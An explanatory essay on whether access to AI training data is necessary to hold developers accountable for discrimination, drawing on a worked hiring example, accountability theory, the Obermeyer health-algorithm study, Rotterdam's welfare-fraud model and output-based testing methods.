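# Is training data transparency necessary to hold AI developers accountable for discrimination?

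## What it means to open training data and to hold a developer to account

Training data transparency is any arrangement that lets people outside an AI developer learn about the data used to train its model. It ranges from a paragraph on the company's website to a copy of the whole dataset. People ask for it for many reasons, including copyright and privacy, and one of the most persistent is discrimination. A model that screens job applicants or scores loan requests may treat people worse because of their race, sex, age or another legally protected trait. Many who want to hold developers accountable for this argue that it is impossible without seeing the data. Others reply that records of a model's decisions already reveal discrimination, and that the data explains less than advocates of transparency suppose.

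Burrows (2026) reports in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that many workers now apply for jobs through AI screeners. A former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, she says qualified people are being shut out because the data does not sufficiently reflect all workers. Even if she is right about the cause, whether outsiders must see the data depends on what we mean by the vague phrases "seeing the data" and "holding a developer to account".

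### How a hiring model learns

Take an invented case. A software vendor gathers 50,000 old job applications from employers who are its clients. Each record holds some features (years of experience, number of qualifications, whether the applicant's career has a gap of more than a year) and a label, the recorded quantity that the model should predict. Here the label is whether a recruiter invited the applicant to an interview. The vendor wants a formula that turns the features into a good guess at the label. A simple one multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

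z = b + w₁ × experience + w₂ × qualifications + w₃ × career gap

It then converts z into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The three weights and the constant b are the model's parameters, which training sets automatically. Training starts from arbitrary values, compares p with the label across the records, adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats until the error stops falling. The largest models have billions of parameters instead of four, but their training works on the same principle.

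Now suppose that the recruiters in the old records tended to pass over people with career gaps. Training will then give w₃ a negative value, say −1.2. An applicant with z = 0.5 and no gap gets a predicted chance of 62%. The same applicant with a gap has z = −0.7 and gets 33%. If an employer interviews everyone above 50%, this applicant gets an interview only without the gap. The records don't include sex, but if 30% of the women who apply have a gap, against 10% of the men, and the applicants are otherwise alike, the tool passes 70% of the women and 90% of the men. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, which for women is 70/90, or 0.78. The career gap is a proxy, a feature that carries information about a protected trait without recording it directly.

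The vendor is the developer of this tool. A supermarket chain that buys it and screens applicants with it is the deployer.

### Training data, test data and outcome data

The 50,000 records are training data, which *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines as data "used for training an AI system through fitting its learnable parameters". A careful vendor keeps some records out of the fitting and uses them afterwards as test data, to check how well the model predicts labels it was not trained on. The Act uses the term validation data for records that help a developer tune settings outside the learned parameters. Once the supermarket chain has run the tool for a year, there will also be outcome data, which show whom the tool passed, whom it rejected, and the sex or ethnicity of those who disclosed it.

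Good results on test data are weak evidence that a model is fair. If the vendor sets aside 5,000 of its old applications for testing, they reflect the same recruiters' habits as the rest, so a model that reproduces those habits will score well on them. Outcome data comes from the system's actual use. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) separates records *about* a system, which cover how people commissioned, built and monitored it, from records *from* a system, which cover how it ran. The paper puts training and testing datasets in the first group. Outcome data belongs in the second, and the deployer often holds it, not the developer.

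Legal texts can use these terms in confusing ways. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, and its rules tell auditors to use "historical data". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) explains that this means data from employers' use of the tool, which is outcome data. A reader could wrongly take the term to mean the old applications used to train the tool. The rules define "test data" as any other data, including synthetic applications, and auditors may use it only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result. A company can therefore comply with the law without disclosing its training data.

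A model can also be trained in stages, with different data at each stage. If the vendor builds its screener on a general-purpose language model, the old applications are used only in the last stage. Another company will already have trained the model on text and then tuned it with examples and human ratings (post-training). The vendor may never have seen most of the training data.

### How much of the data, and who receives it

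Opening training data can mean many things, which Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) sort into two levels by what outsiders receive. The lower level consists of documents about the data, and the upper level is access to the data itself. Their paper, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, argues that current disclosure rules fall short in what they specify, how authorities enforce them and what they change in practice.

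| Level | What the outsider gets | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | Size, sources, processing steps, presence of personal or copyrighted material | "50,000 applications from client employers; names removed" |
| 1b. Supply chain information | How, when and from whom the data came; consent, licences, vendors, the workers who labelled it | "Twelve employers; each label records a recruiter's decision" |
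| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no on whether a given item is in the dataset | A rejected applicant learns whether her old application is in there |
| 2b. Subset access | Part of the data, or a limited set of samples | 2,000 of the records |
| 2c. Full access | Every record behind one or more stages of training, validation and testing | All 50,000 records, including those the vendor held back for testing |

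Each level is enough for only some purposes. A reader can learn from the documents whether the vendor drew on varied sources. But judging how well the records represent the people who apply for jobs requires, according to Shen and colleagues, either a sufficiently large random sample or the whole dataset. Randomness matters because a vendor that picks the sample could choose records that make the dataset look more representative than it is. Readers of the documents also largely have to take the developer's word. For example, querying the finished model won't show whether people consented to the use of their data.

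Full access includes most of what the lower rungs of the ladder provide, but Shen and colleagues do not count supply chain information among the things it implies, and the hiring case suggests why. The 50,000 rows would show who got an interview, but not that one client had told its recruiters to avoid applicants over fifty. An investigator would need to see the paperwork or talk to the recruiters to find that out.

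Shen and colleagues also observe that fully checking the quality of training data often takes more access than current policy mandates. This fairly describes what developers must tell the public, but it is less true of what they must show a regulator, so who gets access should be considered separately from how much access they get. Under *Article 74* of the AI Act, national market surveillance authorities get full access to the training, validation and testing datasets behind high-risk systems, as far as their tasks require it, and must keep what they obtain confidential. Hiring tools are high-risk, so an official could examine a vendor's entire dataset without a rejected applicant seeing any of it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has, however, postponed the main duties on such tools until 2 December 2027. The same law lets public bodies that enforce non-discrimination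 rights obtain information and documentation through the market surveillance authorities.

Auditors are harder to classify because their role depends on who hired them. Cen and Alur distinguish between internal auditors, who work for the organisation being audited, external auditors, whom it hires, and third-party auditors, whom it does not hire. Third-party auditors include regulators, journalists and non-profits. Other writers use these terms differently, so it is safest to check who chose and paid the auditor in each case. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that organisations rarely share the results of internal audits, so an internal team may have complete access to the data and still do little for anyone outside.

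Litigants can get access to training data if a court allows it. Shen and colleagues mention a US district court that allowed data owners to inspect developers' training data for unauthorised use of their content. The dispute was not about discrimination, but it shows that a private party can reach the upper levels of the scheme even if developers have no general duty to publish their data.

### What accountability consists of

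In ordinary speech, "accountable" is a term of praise, close to "responsible" or "open". In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens complained that the word had become a catch-all for good intentions and proposed a narrower meaning that one can check against facts. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

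Bovens's definition requires a duty to explain, so a company that publishes what it likes when it likes does not meet it. Others must also be able to question the company, so disclosure alone is not enough, however detailed. The company need not actually face consequences, but if none are possible, it is merely providing information. Bovens prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries secure redress without the power to formally punish anyone.

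Bovens wrote about public authorities in the European Union, and AI researchers have since borrowed his scheme. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats developers and deployers as the actors, and a court, supervisor or auditor as the forum. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as another party, with courts often settling disputes over harm. Including the public suits discrimination cases well because the people with the grievance are neither the vendor nor the judge.

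Two of Bovens's observations bear directly on training data. He points out that transparency does not amount to accountability, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. If the vendor posted all 50,000 records online but no agency or court had the power to question it, the vendor would be transparent but not accountable. He also describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that outsiders struggle to work out who did what. Here, the recruiters made the original decisions, the vendor turned them into labels, the supermarket chain chose the 50% cut-off, and perhaps another company supplied the underlying language model. A forum can avoid part of this problem by holding an organisation as a whole to account instead of trying to identify the employee at fault, but it still has to decide which organisation.

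A forum also needs a standard by which to judge, and US employment law offers two. The UNC School of Government's *Anti-Discrimination Law Under the Second Trump Administration* (2025) explains that an applicant can show disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, or disparate impact, where a policy that looks neutral burdens a protected group without adequate justification. A vendor that deducted points from women for being women would be engaging in disparate treatment, while the weight on career gaps might have a disparate impact. EU law has a rough counterpart to disparate impact in indirect discrimination. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*, the US Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and the April 2025 order seeks to end its use as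 far as possible. Law360's *High Court To Weigh Disparate Impact* reports that a case centred on this kind of liability is headed to the Supreme Court. The evidence a complainant needs depends a good deal on the precise tests that courts apply, but the basic contrast is between a developer's purpose and a tool's effects.

### Four tasks

*An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, for whom holding someone to account involves establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards to conduct, and having the capacity to sanction. When a model discriminates, these four tasks require different evidence.

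*Detecting a disparity* means finding out that the tool passes 70% of women and 90% of men. Outcome data can show this. Black-box access, which lets an investigator submit inputs and see outputs but nothing more, can also show it in part. For example, the investigator could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the career gap.

*Explaining the disparity* means finding its cause, but "cause" can mean two things here. It can mean the weight of −1.2 that the model puts on career gaps, which anyone who can examine the trained model can find. It can also mean whatever led the model to learn that weight. The old recruiters may have been prejudiced, the records may have held so few people with gaps that a handful of unlucky cases determined the weight, or people with gaps may really have had weaker applications in ways that the other features missed. An investigator would want the records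 to choose among these explanations, so on the face of it the case for demanding training data is strongest here.

*Assigning responsibility* means deciding which organisation should answer, and for what. Cen and Alur point out that a trained model gives an auditor no insight into its developers' process and reasoning, although intent matters in much of US law. The training data would add little, since a table of old applications does not show whether the vendor knew about the recruiters' habits or checked for them. Emails, test reports and contracts are more likely to show this.

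*Ordering a remedy* can mean stopping the tool's use, compensating applicants, removing a feature or making the vendor retrain the model. A regulator can order a halt without knowing anything about the dataset, but somebody has to know what is wrong with the labels before they can be corrected. Some repairs fall between these two and leave the dataset unchanged. For example, Shen and colleagues note that a developer can give extra weight in training to records from people under-represented in the data.

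These tasks need not all be done in order. A disparity has to be found before a court can explain it, but the court may well be able to condemn and stop it before anyone has explained it.

### What "necessary" claims

Training data transparency is necessary for accountability if accountability never occurs without it, and sufficient if accountability always follows from it. The vendor that puts its records online but answers to no one shows that transparency is not sufficient. Hardly anyone claims that it is, so the dispute is about whether it is necessary.

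*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) reports that proponents of Bovens's approach regard transparency and explainability as necessary for accountability, though not sufficient. If transparency is understood broadly, this is close to true by definition, since an actor that reveals nothing has explained nothing. But the information that a forum needs might be outcome data, a record of design decisions or the trained model itself, so the claim that transparency about training data is necessary requires a separate argument.

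What training data contains is also a separate question from who can see it, though the two are easy to confuse. Shen and colleagues write that a representative dataset is neither sufficient nor necessary for an unbiased model. That claim is about what the records contain, so someone could accept it and still insist that investigators must see the records, for example to learn what the developer knew.

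Training data transparency is not always necessary if there is even one case in which a forum made a developer explain itself, judged its conduct and exposed it to consequences for discrimination, while nobody outside the company learned anything about the training data. A judgment against the supermarket chain alone would not count, because the vendor would not have been held to account. Nor would a settlement in which the vendor paid but explained nothing, at least on Bovens's definition. Cases in which the data helped, however many, would not prove that it was necessary.

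Even if a counterexample shows that training data isn't always necessary, weaker claims could still be true. Training data might be necessary for one task, such as explaining why a weight took the value it did, but not for others. It might be necessary only where other evidence is missing. If the supermarket chain had deleted its records and the vendor had withdrawn the model, for example, the old applications could be the best evidence left. Or training data might never be strictly necessary but still make investigations cheaper and more likely to succeed, which could be reason enough for a legislator to require its disclosure.

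The claim also changes with how much must be disclosed and to whom. A strong version is that developers can't be held accountable unless the public can download the dataset. A single regulator who held a developer to account using confidential access would refute that version, but would be consistent with the much weaker claim that someone outside the company must know something about where the data came from.

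## The case that accountability depends on access to training data

The argument that a forum can't hold a developer to account for discrimination without the training data runs like this:

1. To hold a developer accountable for discrimination, a forum must establish that a discriminatory outcome occurred, why it occurred, and that the developer could have prevented it.
2. In a model that learns from examples, the cause lies largely in the training data.
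3. Nothing except the training data can establish that cause.
4. So a forum cannot hold a developer accountable for discrimination without access to the training data.

Premises 1 and 3 already yield the conclusion. If a forum has to explain the disparity and only the training data can explain it, the forum needs the training data wherever the cause lies. Premise 2 is meant to make premise 3 believable, but it gives less support than it seems to. A doctor can diagnose lead poisoning from a blood sample without seeing the water pipe. Similarly, a fault in the training data can leave traces in the model's weights, in a manual that defines the label, or in a mismatch between the model's predictions and what later happened to people. The argument therefore depends on whether such traces are enough to explain the disparity, and the best way to find out is to check what evidence past investigators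 had.

### Who defends it

Few people defend the argument in this bare form, but Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein come close in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019). They think algorithms should make discrimination easier to prove, because an investigator can rerun a model with one detail changed, whereas a manager can lie about why he rejected someone, or honestly not know. But they say the law must make developers store every component of the system, including the training data, and open it to examination and experiment. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. At a minimum, they want developers to keep the material for discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit at which each side must hand over evidence. This would give litigants access to the material without requiring developers to publish it.

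*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a 2019 study of a health-care tool by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, says more bluntly that without an algorithm's training data, objective and prediction method, outsiders can only guess at how a disparity arises. *Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights* (Barocas, Bradley and colleagues, 2017) is more guarded. It says that a gap in job offers between white and black applicants might come from a biased process or from real differences in qualifications, and that it is very hard to tell which, especially for a researcher who lacks direct access to the model or the training data, or who doesn't fully understand how the data came about. That difficulty supports a weaker claim than premise 3.

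Others treat training data as one of several things that outsiders need to examine. Yoo (2024), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, points out that a model's variables and weights may not reveal a bias that came from its data, and he calls data disclosure an "essential component" of transparency. He would limit it where copyright, privacy or security law requires, and he also wants developers to disclose their testing before release and evaluation afterwards. Casper and colleagues similarly argue, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, that auditors need many kinds of inside access. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, connects the data to the part of premise 1 about prevention in *Training Data Transparency in AI* (2023). Whether a developer took proper care depends on its choices, starting with how it selected the data, so a court that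 can't examine that selection can't fully judge whether the developer was careful. Hugging Face had in mind the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn, but the reasoning would apply to any law under which a developer's carelessness matters.

The case also has a moral version, which concerns what institutions owe the people they judge. The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) quotes the law professor Hannah Bloch-Wehba, who says that a state that takes away something people are entitled to should at least tell them why. That is hard to disagree with, but an applicant can learn that she was denied an interview because of a career gap without learning why the model penalises career gaps. Only a demand for the second explanation gives a reason to examine the training data.

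### How training data produces a disparity

The claim that discrimination by AI systems stems largely from their data has considerable support. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) sets out the main ways this happens, and later writers have mostly followed its classification.

One way training data can lead to discrimination is through a skewed sample. If few of a vendor's 50,000 past applications came from older people, the model has little data about them. Suppose the vendor wants to estimate the share of a group that recruiters would interview, and the true share is 50%. With 10,000 records from that group, the standard error is half a percentage point, but with 100 records it is five points. Barocas and colleagues add that even a sample that mirrors the population perfectly can serve a minority badly, because a minority that follows a different pattern from the majority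 supplies fewer examples of that pattern.

Sometimes earlier decisions have filtered the records. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires women only if they interviewed badly. All the firm's performance records may be accurate, yet a model trained on them will underrate women, because the best female applicants were never hired and so have no records. Barocas and colleagues describe a real model for predicting complications of pneumonia that treated patients with asthma as safe to send home, although they are at high risk. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the data as people who needed further care.

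The choice of label can also lead to discrimination, even when the label doesn't record the decisions of prejudiced recruiters. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a police force that wants to hire good officers. If it uses the number of arrests as its label, it will select recruits who are good at making arrests rather than those who get on well with the community. A data-entry firm that measures output in hours at work may disadvantage women if they have more to do at home.

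Features can lead to discrimination when a developer collects them unevenly. An employer might look up the rankings of four-year colleges, which white applicants attend at higher rates, but not those of two-year colleges. Or it might record which high school applicants attended but not how well they did there, so that a strong student from a poor school looks the same as a weak student from the same school. Features can also act as proxies, as the career gap does in the hiring example. When several features overlap, training keeps whichever combination predicts best, so race can influence a model's scores even if it isn't one of the features.

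The evidence that would expose each of these faults is often something other than the rows of the dataset.

| Fault | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| Too few records from a group | Counts by group, and figures on who actually applies |
| Records filtered by past decisions | An account of how people came to be in the dataset |
| Biased or ill-chosen label | The definition of the label, and an independent measure of what it stands for |
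| Uneven features | The list of features, and how the developer gathered them |
| Proxies | The trained model, or its outputs for people whose group is known |

Kleinberg and colleagues express the idea of tracing a disparity to its sources in a formula. Let f be an applicant's true productivity and g the label the developer uses in its place. Let h be the function that would turn the available features, r, into a prediction, and t the estimate of h that training produces. D stands for the difference in averages between the advantaged and the disadvantaged group. Then:

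D(t∘r) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h∘r) − D(g)] + [D(t∘r) − D(h∘r)]

The left side is the gap in the model's scores. The right side is the real gap in productivity plus the amounts added by the choice of label, the choice of features and the training procedure, which here includes the choice of training records. Suppose a hiring model scores men 12 points higher than women on average. If the gap is 2 points in true productivity, 8 in recruiters' ratings and 11 in the predictions h would make from the available features, then the label has added 6 points, the features 3 and the training procedure 1.

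The equation always holds, because each term added on the right is subtracted in the next. An investigator with the training data could estimate the 8 from the recruiters' ratings, as long as the records cover the people who apply. But the dataset's only measure of productivity is the recruiters' opinion, so she could not tell how much of the 8 reflects a real difference in productivity and how much reflects prejudice. She would need evidence from outside the dataset, such as the later performance of people hired regardless of their ratings.

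Kusner and Loftus make a more general version of this point in a 2020 *Nature* essay, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. The same dataset can fit many causal explanations, so the data alone generally can't show which one is true. They give the example of visa application records that list each person's country, religion, work and result. The records could look the same whether or not officials considered religion. Finding out whether they did takes experiments or knowledge of how the officials worked.

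Training data is very useful for one test, however. Kleinberg and colleagues propose that outsiders train their own model on the developer's data, with the same label and features. If the outsiders' model predicts much better, the developer either was careless or deliberately made its model worse for some people. This test can miss discrimination, because equally accurate models can still treat groups differently. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest a test that uses none of the developer's real data, in which invented records are fed to the developer's training program. If the invented black applicants are more productive than the white ones and the resulting model still favours white applicants, something is wrong with the program.

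### The health algorithm that predicted cost

Obermeyer and colleagues made the best-known attempt to explain a disparity in a working commercial system. They studied an algorithm that US hospitals and insurers used to find patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health needs. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the algorithm's risk score qualified automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctors for consideration.

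The researchers compared 6,079 black patients with 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile of the score, black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, so black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. They then simulated a fairer system by swapping healthier white patients just above the threshold for sicker black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

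They traced the disparity to the label the algorithm was trained to predict, which was how much a patient would cost. It predicted cost with little racial bias: at the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But black patients cost about $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill black patients are.

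To test this explanation, the researchers trained three models of their own on two-thirds of the hospital's data and evaluated them on the remaining third. The models differed only in their labels, and none of them used race.

| Label | Black share of the highest-risk group |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

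The researchers did not have the vendor's training data, so their study supports opening up such data less strongly than their findings and their remark about guessing suggest. They had the risk scores the algorithm gave to the hospital's patients, the insurance claims that went into those scores, and the patients' later costs and health. They also knew that the label was cost. They fitted their cost model to their own dataset, which they distinguish from the "national training set". They contacted the manufacturer only after finishing the analysis, and did the analysis without its help.

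So the decisive facts were the outcome data, which a customer of the vendor held, and one sentence about what the algorithm predicted. A technical manual could have supplied that sentence. It might even have been possible to infer what the algorithm predicted, since scores that match later costs in both groups but not later illness suggest a model trained on costs. A defender of premise 3 could reply that the hospital's claims were the same kind of data as the vendor's, and so a substitute for the training set. That is true, but if a substitute is enough, the developer's own data isn't necessary.

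The hospital's records could not fully explain why black patients cost less, so the researchers drew on other studies of barriers such as transport and of distrust of the health system. In one trial they cite, black patients randomly assigned to a black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. The national training set would probably not have helped much here, because insurers' payment records do not show what kept a patient away from the clinic.

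The manufacturer's data did help with the remedy. The company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients nationwide and found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The company could do all this in-house without showing anyone the data. Nobody forced it to act, and no regulator or court took part, so this wasn't accountability by Bovens's definition. The study refutes the claim that only the training data can reveal why a model discriminates, but it isn't a complete example of a developer being held to account.

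### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

In Rotterdam, journalists did obtain the training data. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, spent two years seeking the data, model and code behind systems that European governments use to assess benefit claimants. It filed more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, but only Rotterdam gave it enough to examine in detail how a system worked. It published the results with the magazine WIRED.

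The city had built the model with help from the consultancy Accenture and used it from 2017 to 2021 to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. According to Lighthouse Reports' methodology, the model used 315 variables, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It combined 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions about a person and each built to correct the errors of the trees before it. The model gave each person a risk score between 0 and 1, and people in the top tenth faced investigation. The training data consisted of people the city had already investigated, labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud", with honest mistakes counted as fraud.

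The reporters got the training data by accident, even though the city was the most open they found. It released the code, the list of variables, its own evaluations and eventually the model file, but it refused to release the training data, the most sensitive part of the material, citing privacy. Instead it sent a web page of charts showing how each variable was distributed, and the reporters found the real records, without names or postcodes, in the page's source code. The city said this should not have happened. WIRED describes the access as something the reporters negotiated under freedom-of-information laws, which isn't quite right for the training data.

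A fair amount could be established about Rotterdam's model without its training data. The list of variables showed that the model considered people's command of Dutch, a proxy for ethnicity. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which advises the government, has found that selecting people as high-risk by their language is indirect discrimination. The Rotterdam Court of Audit also named fluency in Dutch as a variable that could lead to unwanted discrimination. The city's evaluations showed that the model found fraud only 50% more accurately than picking people at random.

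With the model file, the reporters could test for discrimination directly. They made two copies of a set of records and set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female. Because nothing else differed, any change in a person's score had to come from gender. They tested other variables the same way. WIRED reports that being a parent, a woman, young or not fluent in Dutch raised a person's score.

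This test needs records of some kind, and here the training data helped. The city's charts showed the range of each variable but not which values occur together in real people, so a tester who combined values at random might well create profiles that match no one. The reporters also built a synthetic dataset that resembled the real one and ran every test on both. They preferred the results from the real records except where the two diverged. So they used the training data mainly as a source of realistic profiles, and a sample of current welfare recipients would have worked at least as well.

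It would have been more useful for measuring the actual disparity. The reporters compared the shares of women and men whom the model placed in the high-risk group, but they could do this only for people in the training data, who were not representative of the city's welfare recipients and tended to get higher scores. They also could not find out how often investigations had found fraud among women and among men, because the city refused to release the results, again citing privacy. They could therefore show that the model penalised people for being women, but not whether its errors fell more heavily on women.

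In a summary published by the Pulitzer Center, the reporters said that access to the code, model and training data let them prove ethnic and gender discrimination and show how it works inside the black box. Their results support this for the three together, but most of the proof came from the model. The most telling evidence of what the city could have prevented was in the code, which included a script to check whether people of a given gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented in the high-risk group. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run the script.

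The city had already stopped using the model in 2021, more than a year before it agreed to hand over the model file. WIRED attributes the pause to external, government-backed auditors, who found that citizens couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data could bias its results. The reporters' access helped the public understand the system, but official scrutiny had already halted its use.

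### When the comparison itself needs the data

Some questions are by definition about the training data, so they can't be answered without it. For example, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar asked in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) whether Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written prompts, merely repeats or strengthens the link between gender and occupation in its training images. They could investigate this because the training images and captions came from LAION, a dataset that outsiders could search.

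At first the model seemed to amplify the bias considerably. But the captions in the training data often mention a person's gender, and the researchers' prompts did not. Suppose women appear in 25% of the training images captioned with the word "engineer", but in only 10% of the pictures the model makes when someone asks for an engineer. The model appears to have added 15 percentage points of bias. Now suppose that many of those women appear under captions such as "female engineer", because people tend to mention gender when it surprises them, and that women make up only 15% of the images whose captions just say "engineer". Comparing the model's pictures with those images is fairer, and it shows only 5 points of added bias. When Seshadri and colleagues matched captions and prompts more closely, most of the apparent amplification disappeared.

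Nobody could have made this correction from the model's outputs alone. It affects how to divide the blame between the people who assembled the data and those who trained the model, and what a developer should fix. But it does not change how many women appear in the pictures, so a forum that only wanted to know whether the model under-represents female engineers could find out by counting them.

### Tracing outputs back to training examples

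An investigator with the whole dataset still has to show which records caused the disparity. The most direct method is to remove the suspect records, retrain the model and measure the disparity again. The effect of those records is the original model's disparity minus the retrained model's.

In the hiring example, the weight of −1.2 on career gaps put an otherwise acceptable applicant below the 50% cut-off. Suppose the investigator suspects one client's recruiters, so she removes that client's applications and retrains the model. The weight shrinks to −0.3, while the other parameters hardly change. The applicant's z is now 0.2, so her chance is 55% and she passes. In the simple case where applicants differ only in their career gaps, everyone now passes and the impact ratio rises from 0.78 to 1. The investigator has shown that the disparity depended on that client's records.

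She has shown that the vendor could have avoided the disparity by leaving out one source, which is relevant to whether it could have prevented the harm. To show this, she needed the vendor's training program and the other clients' records as well as the suspect ones. Her finding doesn't prove that the vendor knew, or that those recruiters were prejudiced, since their applicants with career gaps may have been weaker.

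Retraining a large model for every suspicion would cost far too much, so researchers estimate the result. Koh and Liang showed how in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). If a model has learned its parameters θ from n examples, removing one example, z, changes them by approximately

(1/n) × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z, θ)

Here ∇L(z, θ) shows how strongly, and in which direction, the example's error would change if the parameters moved, and H describes how sharply the total error curves around the current parameters. Where it curves gently, one example can shift the parameters a long way. One can then calculate the shift in the disparity from the shift in the parameters. Brunet and colleagues applied this approach to bias in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2019). They estimated which documents in a collection did most to make a model associate certain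 words with men or women. They checked the estimates by removing documents and retraining, and the estimates proved accurate. Their models were small, and the formula's assumptions hold less well in large neural networks, so a court would have reason to ask for at least some retraining as a check.

Search tools are a cheaper way into a dataset. Hugging Face lists several that existed by 2023, including one that searches ROOTS, the text behind the BLOOM language model, and shows matching passages with sensitive details removed. Another of its tools measures how often words occur together, using a quantity with the unwieldy name of normalised pointwise mutual information. If a and b are two words and p is the probability of finding them in a passage, it is

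ln[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))] / −ln p(a, b)

The score is zero if the words occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they do so more often. Suppose "nurse" appears in 0.1% of passages and "she" in 10%. By chance, they would appear together in 0.01% of passages. If they actually appear together in 0.03%, the score is about 0.14. Comparing this with the score for "nurse" and "he" shows which pronoun is more strongly associated with "nurse" in the text, but not whether the model learned the same association.

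OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, works backward from a response by one of the institute's OLMo language models. Within seconds, it finds long, distinctive runs of words in the response that also appear in the model's training data, which contains trillions of words and word fragments, and lets the user read the documents that contain them. If a model produced a slur or a stereotype about some group, OLMoTrace could show that the same sentence was in the training data, where the developer could have found it. Its makers caution against assuming that a matching document caused the response. The model might have produced the same words without it, and a stereotype absorbed from thousands of differently worded passages might produce no match. The method is even less useful for a hiring score, because a number such as 0.33 contains no phrase to look up.

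All these search tools also depend on developers having released their data, and Hugging Face describes a trend towards releasing less. Google released enough for outsiders to rebuild the dataset for its 2019 T5 models, but its 2023 announcement of PaLM 2 described the training data in a single sentence. OpenAI withheld all information about the initial training data of GPT-4. When *The Washington Post* wanted to show readers what kind of text goes into a chatbot such as ChatGPT, it had to analyse Google's older dataset instead. Analysing a substitute can illustrate a problem common to the industry without showing what a particular developer put into its own model.

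## Finding discrimination from a model's outputs alone

Someone has to notice a disparity before anyone can ask which training records caused it. Investigators have two established ways to find one, and neither uses the training data. They can compare how often a system selects people from different groups, or they can submit pairs of applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a name.

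### Comparing selection rates

Suppose a hiring tool screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women and selects 300 of the men and 210 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the women's impact ratio is 21/30, or 0.70. US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths guideline.

A low ratio can be a fluke, so the investigator also needs to know how often a gap this large would arise if the tool really selected both groups at the same rate. Across both groups it selected 510 of 2,000 people, or 25.5%. The two-proportion z statistic divides the observed gap by its standard error:

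z = (0.30 − 0.21) / √[0.255 × 0.745 × (1/1000 + 1/1000)] = 0.09 / 0.0195 ≈ 4.6

Chance alone would produce a gap of at least 4.6 standard errors, in one direction or the other, about four times in a million.

The ratio measures the size of the gap, and z measures how hard the gap is to explain by chance. If the tool had screened only 100 people in each group and selected 30 and 21, the ratio would still be 0.70, but z would be about 1.5, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. With 100,000 people in each group and selection rates of 30% and 29%, the ratio would be 0.97, well above the guideline, but z would be about 4.9.

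So the investigator has good evidence that the tool selects men more often, but she can't yet say why. The men and women may have applied for different jobs. Suppose the tool selects 35% of applicants for warehouse jobs and 10% of applicants for office jobs, whatever their sex. If 800 of the men and 440 of the women applied for warehouse jobs and the rest for office jobs, it would select exactly 300 men and 210 women. She can check this by comparing the rates within each job, which takes one more column of outcome data. If a gap remains, the women may have had weaker qualifications, or the tool may penalise something that has little to do with the work. The totals also don't show whether the vendor or the employer is responsible for the gap, because the rates depend on both the vendor's scores and the employer's cut-off.

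### Changing one detail at a time

A paired test removes differences in qualifications. Economists have long sent employers matching résumés under different names, and the same method works on a model. If a model always gives the same answer to the same application, but accepts it under one name and rejects it under another, the name caused the difference.

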